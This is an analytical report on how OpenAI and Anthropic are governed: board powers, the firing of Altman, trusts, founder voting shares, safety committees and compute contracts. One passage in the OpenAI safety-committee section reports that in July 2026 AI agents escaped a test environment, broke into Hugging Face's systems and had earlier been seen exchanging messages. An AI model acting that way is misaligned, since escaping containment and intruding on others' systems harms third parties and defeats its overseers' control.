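OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary, which capped investors' returns, to help pay for its research. The nonprofit's board kept control of both. Because a nonprofit has no owners, no shareholder could vote the directors out. A simple majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive.

On 17 November 2023 the board had six members. The four who voted to dismiss Altman were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. If any of them had refused, the vote would have failed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, chaired the board but did not know about the meeting, according to Fortune (2023). The four also removed him from the board, and he resigned from the company.

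The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Some examples emerged in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

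None of these witnesses is neutral, since Toner was defending her own decision and Sutskever and Murati have since founded competing labs. But all three described a similar problem from different positions, and there are signs of it before ChatGPT. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) retells parts of a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who drew on interviews with about 260 people. Hao reports that after OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, some researchers thought Microsoft had received more access to their technology than Altman had told them.

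The board's legal power was not seriously in doubt. Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, called choosing and evaluating the chief executive a particularly important duty of a nonprofit board. In his view, a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

### Why he was back within days

The directors named Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, after she tried to rehire Altman and Brockman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Murati was the first to sign, according to 中国企业家杂志. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed.

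Investors had almost no formal power to help Altman. Microsoft had no board seat, and the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI had warned investors that it might be wise to think of their money as a donation. But the directors could not run a leading AI lab without staff or a dependable supply of chips. If they had held out, they might have kept legal control of an organisation that could no longer do much research.

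The staff letter shows how much leverage Altman had, but loyalty was probably not the only reason employees signed it. They were about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale at risk. The board had also given them no evidence on which to judge its decision.

Four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to his return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board.

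The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that the review found a breakdown in trust. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. OpenAI never published the full review, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the complaints were. Altman regained his board seat that March.

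Votes alone would have been a poor measure of Mostaque's or Altman's power. Mostaque kept his job for months because he owned most of Stability AI. Altman owned no stake in OpenAI, and the board fired him in a single meeting, but he had the support of its employees and investors.

### A 26% stake that fills every board seat

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pushed for a different plan. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% at that point, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees together held 47%.

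The foundation can appoint every director of the company, whatever the size of its stake, because it holds a special class of stock called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business, or create most kinds of new shares that could vote on directors. California describes the foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them, so other shareholders may also have some removal rights.

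Like investors with the standard protective provisions, the foundation can block a sale of OpenAI, but none of its listed vetoes covers a contract to buy compute, even a $100 billion cloud deal. The company's own board decides on those contracts.

In practice the two boards have nearly the same members. All the foundation's directors at the time of the restructuring joined the company's board, except Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI said separate boards might pull the organisation in different directions. But the overlap makes the foundation's main power hard to use, because if the company's directors approved a reckless contract, the foundation's directors would have to dismiss themselves from the company's board.

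Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, made this objection in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the directors largely defer to Altman, but this is a journalist's judgment and hard to verify.

The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics, noted in September that the second such director had not yet been named. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI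 customers.

Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined the foundation's board later in September. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) quotes him warning that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. It is unclear whether he also sits on the company's board. If he does not, he would satisfy Delaware's condition. California's wording is narrower because it refers to a "current" foundation director, and that agreement was signed in October 2025, almost a year before he joined.

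### Dismissing Altman under the new bylaws

OpenAI also changed the rule for dismissing its chief executive. Two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors must now agree, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. The change became public through Schizer's analysis for the trial, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026).

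In August 2026, removing Altman took six votes under either the old rule or the new one. The old rule required a simple majority of the foundation's board, which had ten members, including Altman. The new rule requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, of whom there were eight. But Kolter has no vote on the company's board, and three directors can now keep Altman in his job, while the old rule would have required four besides Altman.

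The foundation could still replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. That would take longer than his dismissal by a single video call in 2023, and would give staff and investors more time to object.

### What the safety committee can stop

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

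The committee has used this power. Kolter testified at the trial that it had formally asked for two delays, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had resisted. He did not identify the models, so it is hard to tell whether the delays hurt OpenAI.

A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In May, some staff had noticed agents exchanging messages. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but said there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

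The committee oversees how OpenAI both develops and releases models, so its authority should cover tests like these. But it can act only on what it knows.

The foundation could ask the company for more help. Under the agreement with California, the company must give it reasonable staff and resources free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The foundation might use this right to hire engineers or obtain computing time for its own tests. It also has a financial reason to want the company to grow, since its OpenAI shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

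### From $1.4 trillion to $856 billion

In November 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. He expected the company to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion, so the commitments equalled about 70 years of revenue at that rate.

In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a much lower figure of about $600 billion, Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. That figure covered spending through 2030, according to NDTV's *Who Is Indian-American Uday Ruddarraju?*. By July the forecast for 2030 had risen to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan later found a figure of $856 billion in a presentation from the same month.

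| First reported | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | Through 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | Through 2030 | $150 billion |
| September 2026 | $856 billion | Probably through 2030 | $171 billion |

The shorter period could explain most of the drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, because OpenAI expected its spending to grow over time. But if the eight years run to the end of 2033, it would explain the whole drop only if OpenAI spent $800 billion in the last three years, or about $267 billion a year, more than double the average for the first five. OpenAI had therefore probably scaled back its plans by February or stopped counting deals that it might never complete.

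The July presentation brought the plan back near Altman's original figure. After spending $856 billion through 2030, OpenAI would need to spend about $181 billion a year to reach a total of $1.4 trillion by 2033.

The reason for the two figures in July is less clear. In *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*, 鲍 and 张 describe the $750 billion as spending on cloud infrastructure. The higher figure may include data centres and equipment that OpenAI would build or buy for itself.

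### What OpenAI has signed

These figures are forecasts, which OpenAI can change on its own, but its contracts are harder to change. IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元，低于此前 7500 亿美元传闻* reports a November 2026 estimate by Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein. He calculated that OpenAI's disclosed agreements would cost $614 billion through 2030 if all parties carried them out as planned.

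| Supplier | Approximate size of agreement |
|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion |
| Microsoft | $250 billion |
| Amazon | $138 billion |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion |

The agreements typically last five to eight years, so part of the cost falls after 2030. Moerdler expects annual spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031. The four agreements in the table add up to about $710 billion, which is less than his totals for the years through 2031, so he must have counted others too.

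He estimated that OpenAI had disclosed agreements for about four-fifths of the $750 billion forecast. The remaining $136 billion was only planned, as was $242 billion of the $856 billion. If demand fell short, OpenAI could cancel those plans at little cost, but it would have to renegotiate the agreements with its suppliers.

Even the $614 billion falls due only as suppliers deliver the capacity in stages and each stage comes into use. Delays or cancelled projects would reduce or postpone the bill. Most of the data centre capacity OpenAI has ordered from Oracle was still under development in September 2026. CoreWeave's $22.4 billion is a maximum, and OpenAI may spend less.

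Stability AI persuaded its suppliers to forgive about $300 million of future obligations. OpenAI's agreement with Oracle is a thousand times larger, and equals almost half of the $638 billion in contracted work that Oracle had yet to deliver. Oracle is borrowing and selling shares to build the data centres, so a concession that large would be much harder for it to absorb. Moerdler thinks large cloud companies face limited contract risk in the short term. He worries more about what would happen to specialised suppliers that depend on expensive finance if compute stopped being scarce.

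Microsoft is both a shareholder in OpenAI and a supplier of its compute, as Nvidia is at Thinking Machines, so it is a poor check on OpenAI's spending on compute. OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft as part of its 2025 restructuring, according to Converge Digest.

### The finance chief's doubts

Press accounts in April 2026 described a disagreement between Altman and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. Friar reportedly doubted that the company could pay for its future computing contracts. She did not report to Altman, and OpenAI had left her out of some meetings. Directors had also questioned the deals. Altman and Friar jointly denied that they disagreed about buying compute.

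If the accounts are right, the reporting line may have mattered as much as the disagreement. A finance chief who learns of a contract after the negotiations has missed the chance to ask for better terms and can only work out how to pay for it. She also needs a reliable way to reach the directors, because the chief executive may not pass on her doubts.

The agreement with California requires the company to have an Audit and Risk Committee made up entirely of independent directors. This should give a finance chief a way to raise her concerns without going through Altman. In September 2026, however, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee existed.

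The directors' reported questions suggest the board was paying attention, though no director is known to have blocked a contract. Altman does not control their votes, so they could have refused to approve a deal. But they would have remembered what happened to the directors who voted to fire him, and they may also have found his case persuasive.

The joint denial is weak evidence against the accounts, because a finance chief who publicly doubted that her company could pay its suppliers would make it harder to raise the money. Friar may also have supported buying compute in general while worrying about the size or timing of particular contracts.

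### Did scarce chips prove Altman right?

By September 2026 Friar was defending the early purchases in public. In a podcast interview that 赵 describes in *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？*, she said computing capacity she had bought a year earlier would now sell for three to five times what she had paid. She compared the spending to building railways, because the capacity takes one to three years to arrive and OpenAI has to pay for it well before then.

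The shortage was real. An unnamed source told The New York Times that OpenAI still felt very short of compute, and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said suppliers could meet only about 70% of demand. CoreWeave's price increases that summer also suggest a shortage, though they totalled 37.5%, much less than the rise Friar described. Her figure is her own estimate and may refer to particular equipment.

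Higher prices are a good argument for having bought early, but they do not fully resolve doubts about whether OpenAI can pay. Suppose OpenAI agreed to pay $10 billion a year for capacity that would now cost $30 billion. If it needs the capacity, it saves $20 billion a year, but it still has to find the $10 billion. Reselling the capacity would help only if the contract allows it and other buyers want it. OpenAI would be most likely to need to resell in a weak market, when prices would probably be falling.

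OpenAI's forecast cash use depends heavily on sales. The company was on track to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and expected to use another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It expected revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. If customers pay promptly, those figures imply total spending of about $145 billion that year. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and OpenAI still spent that much, it would use about $75 billion of cash.

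Investors had become more cautious. In early November, after shares in AI companies had fallen sharply, Friar denied that OpenAI had scaled back its fundraising, according to CNA's *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. She said that business had grown by 70% in a single quarter. By December, OpenAI was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target of at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. The new target would cover about half the cash OpenAI expected to use in 2027.

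A stock-market listing could raise more money. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, but the company later postponed it. Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году* reports that Brockman, who returned to the company with Altman, thinks OpenAI will be ready to list in 2027. A public prospectus would let outsiders compare the compute commitments with audited accounts for the first time.

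So far, the shortage supports Altman's decision to buy early, but it cannot show that OpenAI bought the right amount, because the largest payments are still several years away.

The people managing the purchases have also changed. Sachin Katti gave up his job overseeing infrastructure in October 2026 after about a year. His successor, Uday Ruddarraju, formerly of xAI, had worked with the same teams since 2025, which should help. But two other infrastructure leaders left earlier that year, and few of the executives who negotiated these contracts may still be at OpenAI when the largest payments are due.

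### Altman's investments in other companies

Altman owns no OpenAI shares. His wealth comes largely from other investments, including stakes in Reddit, the payments company Stripe and the fusion-energy company Helion, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. His reported salary is about $76,000 a year, while Brockman's OpenAI stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. Altman now regrets turning down shares and has called the decision a "big trust-destroying thing".

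Suppose OpenAI overpays a supplier by $100 million, and its chief executive owns 5% of that supplier. He gains $5 million. If he owned 10% of OpenAI, he would also lose $10 million and have a good reason to object. A chief executive with no OpenAI shares has no loss to offset the gain.

Altman has invested in chipmakers that made agreements with OpenAI. Wired reported in December 2023 that OpenAI had signed a non-binding agreement in 2019 to buy $51 million of chips from Rain, a startup he had personally invested in. He was also an early investor in Cerebras, which agreed in January 2026 to supply OpenAI with computing power worth more than $10 billion. Neither investment shows that OpenAI paid too much, and it had good reasons to look for alternatives to Nvidia.

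After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy and setting up a whistleblower hotline. Two months later, it signed a data agreement with Reddit and disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder. OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the negotiations, and its independent directors had approved the deal. This is a sensible way to handle such a conflict, and it gives shareholders more protection than Tesla's had when Musk exchanged chip deliveries between his companies.

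OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to have a robust conflict-of-interest policy, but the company has not disclosed the details, so outsiders cannot check when Altman must leave the room or whether the rules cover investments he holds through a fund. The directors approving a deal may also have conflicts, since some run companies that do business with OpenAI.

### The 20% promised to safety research

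A company that buys compute must also decide which researchers get to use it. In July 2023, four months before Altman's dismissal, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike, another senior researcher, led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

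The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of compute, so OpenAI could keep it even if safety research fell far behind the rest of the lab. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 million chip-hours by July 2023. The team would receive 20 million, or 5 million a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over four years. If the company was using 200 million chip-hours a year by the fourth year, the team's share would be 2.5%.

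Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never gave it even the promised compute and repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike had resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. His complaint supports the report but does not establish how much compute the team received.

Altman replied publicly that Leike was right, that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it. He did not say how much compute the team had used, and OpenAI has never published that figure, so nobody outside the company can measure the shortfall.

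The team had no apparent way to enforce the promise. A guaranteed monthly quota would have quickly shown whether the team was getting its share. Someone outside the research groups would also have had to settle disputes, because chips given to safety research could not be used for products or other experiments. Sutskever was on the board when OpenAI made the promise, but he lost his seat after Altman's return.

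OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left, and moved its work to other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic. Later that month OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model but has no known power to reserve chips for safety research.

In October 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company was holding back its next model for more safety work, but that this did not mean a major shift of compute towards safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*. Safety researchers may need less computing power than the teams training new models, so a small share may be enough. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its compute goes to safety.

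## Anthropic: founders, an independent trust and long-term compute contracts

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, splits control between its founders and an independent trust. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 and together hold a majority of the votes on most shareholder questions. The trust elects four of the seven directors.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Several of these investors also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power. Shortly before the listing,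 Anthropic had about $900 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute.

### One share with 50.1% of the votes

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the public draft of its prospectus, lists five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share |
| F | Founder LLC, which owns a single share | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
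| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |

Founder LLC's members are chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister and company president Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' guide to the voting structure, *Anthropic IPO*. As Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, this means any four of them can decide a general shareholder vote. Dario Amodei therefore needs the agreement of three other founders, whereas Musk can decide a vote at SpaceX alone.

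The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a separate article, puts these at 1.6% of the total votes for each founder after the listing. If all seven agree, they cast 50.1% + 7 × 1.6% = 61.3% of the votes.

New shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% of Anthropic's voting rights, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. Ordinary super-voting shares, by contrast, lose some of their power each time a company sells stock. Anthropic can therefore keep issuing shares to pay for compute without its founders losing their majority.

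If the founders deadlock, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportion as all other votes, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's reading of the prospectus and its earlier drafts. Seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, so this rule matters mainly if one abstains or leaves. For example, if six founders split three to three on a proposal and 60% of the other votes favour it, the Class F votes also split 60–40 and the proposal passes.

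The founders' control has no expiry date, but it depends on whether they stay and keep some stock. Each can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing before losing their vote in Founder LLC, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. For a founder with about 237 million shares, the remaining 2% is about 4.7 million shares, worth roughly $390 million at the offer price. If all seven kept only that minimum, they would together own about 0.25% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes. By comparison, Musk needs about 3.6% of SpaceX's shares to choose most of its board.

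This generous limit also has a charitable purpose. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares, and under a stricter limit they could have lost their votes by doing so.

The AI newsletter thezvi, in a close review of the prospectus, predicts that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. How many would have to leave is unclear.

### Who chooses the trustees

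Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to help balance profit against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trustees elect directors but do not manage the business.

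The trustees' independence is open to question because Anthropic's board, which included founders, chose the first trustees. Under the arrangement announced in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. A founder who helps choose the first trustees can therefore influence who holds the job years later, even without a say in later elections. But someone had to choose the first group, and those trustees may still disagree with the founders.

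It is also unclear how much the trust really chooses the directors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan to the board and that the trust's appointees now made up a majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked in an online discussion whether the trust really elects a majority and answered "Kinda". If managers propose a candidate and the trustees merely agree, the trust has used its legal power but made little of the choice itself. But the trustees can also remove the directors they elect, which gives those directors some reason to listen to them.

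### Dismissing Dario Amodei

The board hires and fires the chief executive. Four votes are ordinarily enough on a board of seven, so the trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei even if every founder objected. If one of the four refused, the trustees could replace that director and the board could vote again.

The founders could not reverse the decision by voting out those four directors, because the Class F share has no vote on their seats, though it controls the election of the other three. If six founders wanted Amodei to go and the trust's directors wanted him to stay, the founders could fill only three seats and would lose the board vote four to three.

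However, thezvi calls one of the trust's four seats "trickier" than the others. If the trust does not fully control that seat, it can count on only three votes and must persuade a fourth director.

The dismissal might be reversed, as Altman's was at OpenAI in 2023 with help from staff and Microsoft. Amazon and Google have similar leverage over Anthropic. Each owns a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and although their Class N shares carry no ordinary votes, Anthropic depends on their data centres.

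### Selling the company

A merger normally needs the board's approval and then a majority of the shareholder votes. The trust's directors can block a merger at the board stage, and any four founders can block it in the shareholder vote.

Even if a buyer offered 50% more than the market price and every shareholder outside Founder LLC wanted to accept, the offer would fail if the trust's directors opposed it. It would also fail if the directors supported it but four founders did not, because the other shareholders have only 49.9% of the votes. Buying every Class A share on the market would not give the buyer control either, since those shares carry the same 49.9% and could not elect any director without the founders or the trust.

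Outside shareholders are no better protected against a cheap sale. The board and four founders can approve a low offer even if every other shareholder votes against it, though Delaware courts can ordinarily review whether the directors acted properly.

For now, the founders would gain a great deal from a high price. A premium of $40 a share would be worth about $9.5 billion to a founder with 237 million shares, and about $190 million to one who had parted with 98% of them. Giving their shares away will reduce the founders' financial reason to accept a good offer without reducing their power to refuse it.

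### Abolishing the trust

Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust before the listing. The new share classes seem to have changed who has the most power over the trust. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule it. It is unclear what majority they need, or whether the investors kept any of their power to end the trust.

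Employees vote through Class E shares. They receive votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The Class E shares cease to exist when the founders' Class F share does.

An ordinary change to a Delaware company's charter begins with a board resolution, and the trust's directors could decline to propose a change that abolished the trust. The founders and employees can therefore overrule the trust only if the charter lets them bypass the board.

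This power also matters if the trust dismisses Amodei, because the other founders could ask employees to help them remove the trust, and employees would probably be sympathetic to a popular chief executive. The trust is safest when employees think the founders are wrong, or at least disagree among themselves about it. Employees who have pledged much of their stock may care more about the company's purpose than about its share price, but they still work for the founders.

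Outside investors can now do little to threaten the trust. The trust is better protected from shareholders who want higher profits, but it also depends more on the people it might need to restrain.

### Guardians who do too little or too much

The independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's is an example, well known to corporate lawyers, of a guardian that quarrelled with a company's owner. Unilever agreed to the board when it bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and some American states responded by selling Unilever investments. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, and the board sued.

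*AI Corporate Governance and Ben and Jerry's Risk* applies this problem to AI labs. It argues that self-appointed guardians may do too little to protect a company's mission or go too far in pursuing it, and that the company's owners cannot easily replace them in either case. Ben & Jerry's is mainly evidence of guardians going too far, but the sale of its Israeli business also shows that an owner can bypass a guardian with real legal rights.

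The danger that a guardian will do too little is harder to document, because inaction leaves few records. thezvi thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Trustees who lack their own technical staff may have to rely on managers to tell them whether a model is dangerous. Even a guardian with strong powers can lose them if they become costly to the company. One person interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement because its structure was hurting a stock-market listing.

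The paper nevertheless prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because, according to Fortune, investors had a way to end the trust. That power protects against trustees who intervene too much, but it may also discourage them from intervening when they should, since they know that others can abolish the trust. The paper's argument also relies on the company's structure as of June. If founders and employees now hold the power to override the trust, outside investors can no longer rely on that power for protection.

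Another reply is that the trustees can judge a risky model more impartially than a director who owns shares, because they don't gain from higher profits. But they also wouldn't lose any money if they needlessly delayed a good model and cost the company billions.

Anthropic defends founder control partly by pointing to the founders themselves. It told investors that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times. The article also notes that the group has stayed together for five years and that the plan spreads power more widely than SpaceX's does. Seven people with equal votes can restrain one another better than a single founder can restrain himself. But they left OpenAI together and have worked closely ever since, so they may share blind spots.

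The first draft of the prospectus had no founder share, and the trust's power to elect the board was the main form of control. A later draft added one, Class F. The Legal 500 describes the result as a double restraint, with the trust choosing the board and the founders holding the vote. This also means that both groups can refuse what investors want.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as needed to make new models safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. thezvi found the prospectus more cautious and took it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The trust's directors could hold Amodei to his broader promise, but no outside shareholder has the votes to.

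### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

The prospectus has much more detail on Anthropic's compute contracts than is available for most AI labs. The cloud amounts below come from a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes the Broadcom lease, based on reporting by Fortune.

| Supplier | Amount | Length | Right to cancel |
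|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $111 billion | Seven to ten years for the cloud agreements as a group | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon Web Services | $110 billion | As above | As above |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | As above | As above |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | To 2033 and 2034 respectively | Not reported separately |
| Company leasing out Broadcom equipment | $63 billion | Deliveries from 2027 | Not reported |
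| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029 | 90 days' notice |

Anthropic cannot cancel most of the cloud agreements. A new company, financed by three banks and the investment firm Blackstone, will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must pay the difference. For example, if $40 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $20 billion, Broadcom pays $29 billion − $20 billion = $9 billion, and the lenders lose the remaining $11 billion.

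This guarantee makes the lease cheaper to finance but gives the lenders less reason to watch Anthropic's spending. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a Columbia Business School professor, warned that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

Anthropic can also cover some lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes at 9% interest. If Anthropic fails to meet agreed revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Each $1 billion of notes would then convert into shares worth about $1.18 billion. This would dilute other shareholders, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the votes.

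### From $450 billion to $900 billion

Reports in autumn 2026 gave very different totals for Anthropic's commitments, largely because they counted different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains two of the figures, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the most recent total.

| Total | What it counts |
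|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years |
| At least $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential draft |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch's sum of commitments and possible spending |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase and lease commitments in the amendment of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The same measure in the amendment of 10 November |

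The $450 billion covers only computing power rented from cloud companies, while the $900.9 billion also includes leases and other purchases and runs to 2045. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives a total of about $637 billion for contracts with seven named suppliers, including Broadcom.

Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall before the end of 2030. This total happens to be almost the same as the value of the cloud agreements, so the two are easy to confuse. But the total covers commitments of every kind through 2030, while some of the cloud payments fall after that year.

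The $900.9 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of arrangements without fixed dollar amounts, Mint reports. Not all of that total is equally binding. About 80% of the $518 billion in the earlier draft, or roughly $414 billion, was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

### Can it pay?

The commitments average $46.8 billion a year from October 2026 to the end of 2045, but half of the money is due by the end of 2030.

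| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117.2 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30.0 billion |

Anthropic will presumably sign new contracts before 2031, so the lower figure for later years is no forecast of its spending.

Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that pace. This would almost cover the first year's commitments, before wages and other expenses. Revenue would have to rise by another 73% to match the average annual commitment for the following years. That is less demanding for a company whose revenue grew by 47% in one quarter, though its compute bill grew faster, by about 77%, according to Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever*.

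Anthropic also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing added about $79.4 billion and the private sale $26 billion, for a total of about $237 billion before fees. The company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had nearly all of it. Its net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 mainly reflects accounting charges on convertible notes, which grow when the company becomes more valuable.

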